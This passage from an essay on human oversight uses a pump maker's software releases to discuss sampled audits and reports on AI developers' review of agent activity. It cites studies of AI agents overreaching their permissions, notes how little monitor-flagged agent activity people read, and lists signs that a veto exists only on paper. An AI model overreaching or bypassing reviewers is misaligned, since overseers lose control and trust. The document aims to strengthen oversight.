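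Random sampling also lets the company estimate the defect rate. If an auditor who catches 70% of defective changes examines 427 randomly chosen changes and finds no defects, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all changes are defective. It can't learn this from hurried approvals, because the reviewers' catch rate is unknown.

No published experiment appears to have compared approving every software release with auditing a sample of them. In the closest study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, some of which went beyond what it should have done. One group approved actions individually, and another wrote four rules in advance. Among the first 94 participants in the analysis, the group with rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than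 the group that approved actions individually (95% confidence interval 10 to 40 points).

That is evidence against replacing individual approval with rules that users write themselves. It doesn't test Ghanem's prediction, because nobody audited a sample, and 18 actions are too few to exhaust anyone. Individual approval was also unreliable, since people in that group approved 40% of the overreaching actions the system showed them.

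Outside the laboratory, people who face too many approval requests often stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved requests that didn't explain what the action would do. Because these are all reports of problems, they can't show how often automatic approval is safe, but they suggest that people who are required to approve every action may start doing so automatically.

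The pump maker should still have a person approve every change that could affect a dose. It could test Ghanem's prediction by randomly assigning low-risk changes to either individual approval or sampled audit.

### What AI developers disclose about their own decisions

AI developers face the same question when their agents help build the next generation of models. Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research, report that people review less than 0.01% of agents' activity inside the companies that publish figures. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. These figures cover safety monitoring of what agents do, not review of the code that reaches customers.

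Researchers have tested some AI monitors with planted failures, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. The companies may have run tests privately, but outsiders have no figures for how often reviewers catch failures. Apollo runs tests of this kind on AI monitors and may benefit if governments require more of them, but this does not change the lack of published tests of human reviewers.

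According to the public sources that Pistillo and colleagues reviewed, people still make the most consequential decisions at these companies, such as whether to deploy a model. It is less clear which decisions the companies have committed to reserving for people. Anthropic, for example, is considering a requirement for human approval of "certain decisions" but hasn't said which. A company that has never listed its reserved decisions can delegate one to an agent without breaking any commitment.

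Pistillo and colleagues want each company to disclose:

- which decisions only people may authorise, such as starting a large training run, deploying a model internally or shutting down an agent;
- how often those people reject deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents;
- every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway.

One paper asks a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to develop a reporting standard, with independent examiners checking what companies report. Outside access can be limited, however. Most of the decisive evidence was redacted in what the paper calls the most extensive independent assessment so far.

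The list and the test are both necessary, because a company could reserve every important decision for a person who approves whatever the agent recommends, or have an excellent reviewer whom agents can bypass. The third disclosure reveals a bypass only if the company notices it, so the pump maker should regularly compare the software installed on its pumps with the exact builds that its reviewers signed. If a pump has an unsigned build, the veto has failed, even if the software works perfectly.

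Companies that also rely on people to halt agents should measure how long this takes. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Reviewing 5,000 flagged transcripts from a large incident at 50 a week would take almost two years, though a company would presumably add reviewers in an emergency.

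### Signs of a veto that exists only on paper

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but give people little real power. It recommends checking whether reviewers have been able to change outcomes, and whether they have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently. Most of the warning signs could also have an innocent explanation, so the company should investigate before blaming anyone.

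| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has ever refused a release | Few defects reach the reviewer | Plant faults, and re-examine a sample of past approvals |
| Approvals rise while written comments fall | The builder has improved | Rotate reviewers, and give long runs of approvals a second look |
| The queue needs more hours than the reviewer has | A temporary peak | Hold the excess, or make releases smaller |
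| Her reasons repeat the builder's report | The report is right | Compare them with the note she wrote first, and give her evidence from another source |
| Executives overrule almost every refusal | She rejects too much | Ask an outside expert to judge a sample of the disputes, and track what happened on the wards |
| Customers hear the release date before she sees the software | The date depends on her approval | Announce dates only after approval |
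| Engineers can install a build she rejected | Someone needs emergency access | Remove the access, or require a second signature and an alert to her |

A drill can test the technical block. The reviewer rejects a harmless build without warning, and the company watches what happens over the next few days. If the build reaches a test pump, someone has bypassed her rejection. If it stays blocked but a manager calls three times to ask her to reconsider, the software controls work, but the company has failed to protect her from pressure.

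Low scores should count first against whoever designed the arrangement. A reviewer who catches 20% of faults in one hour and 70% in four needs more time, and disciplining her would shift the blame in the way Green describes. The accountable executive should answer for the catch rate, the length of the queue and every overruled refusal. If the catch rate stays low after the reviewer has the time and evidence she needs, the company should stop citing her review as a safeguard and decide whether the software is safe enough to release without it.
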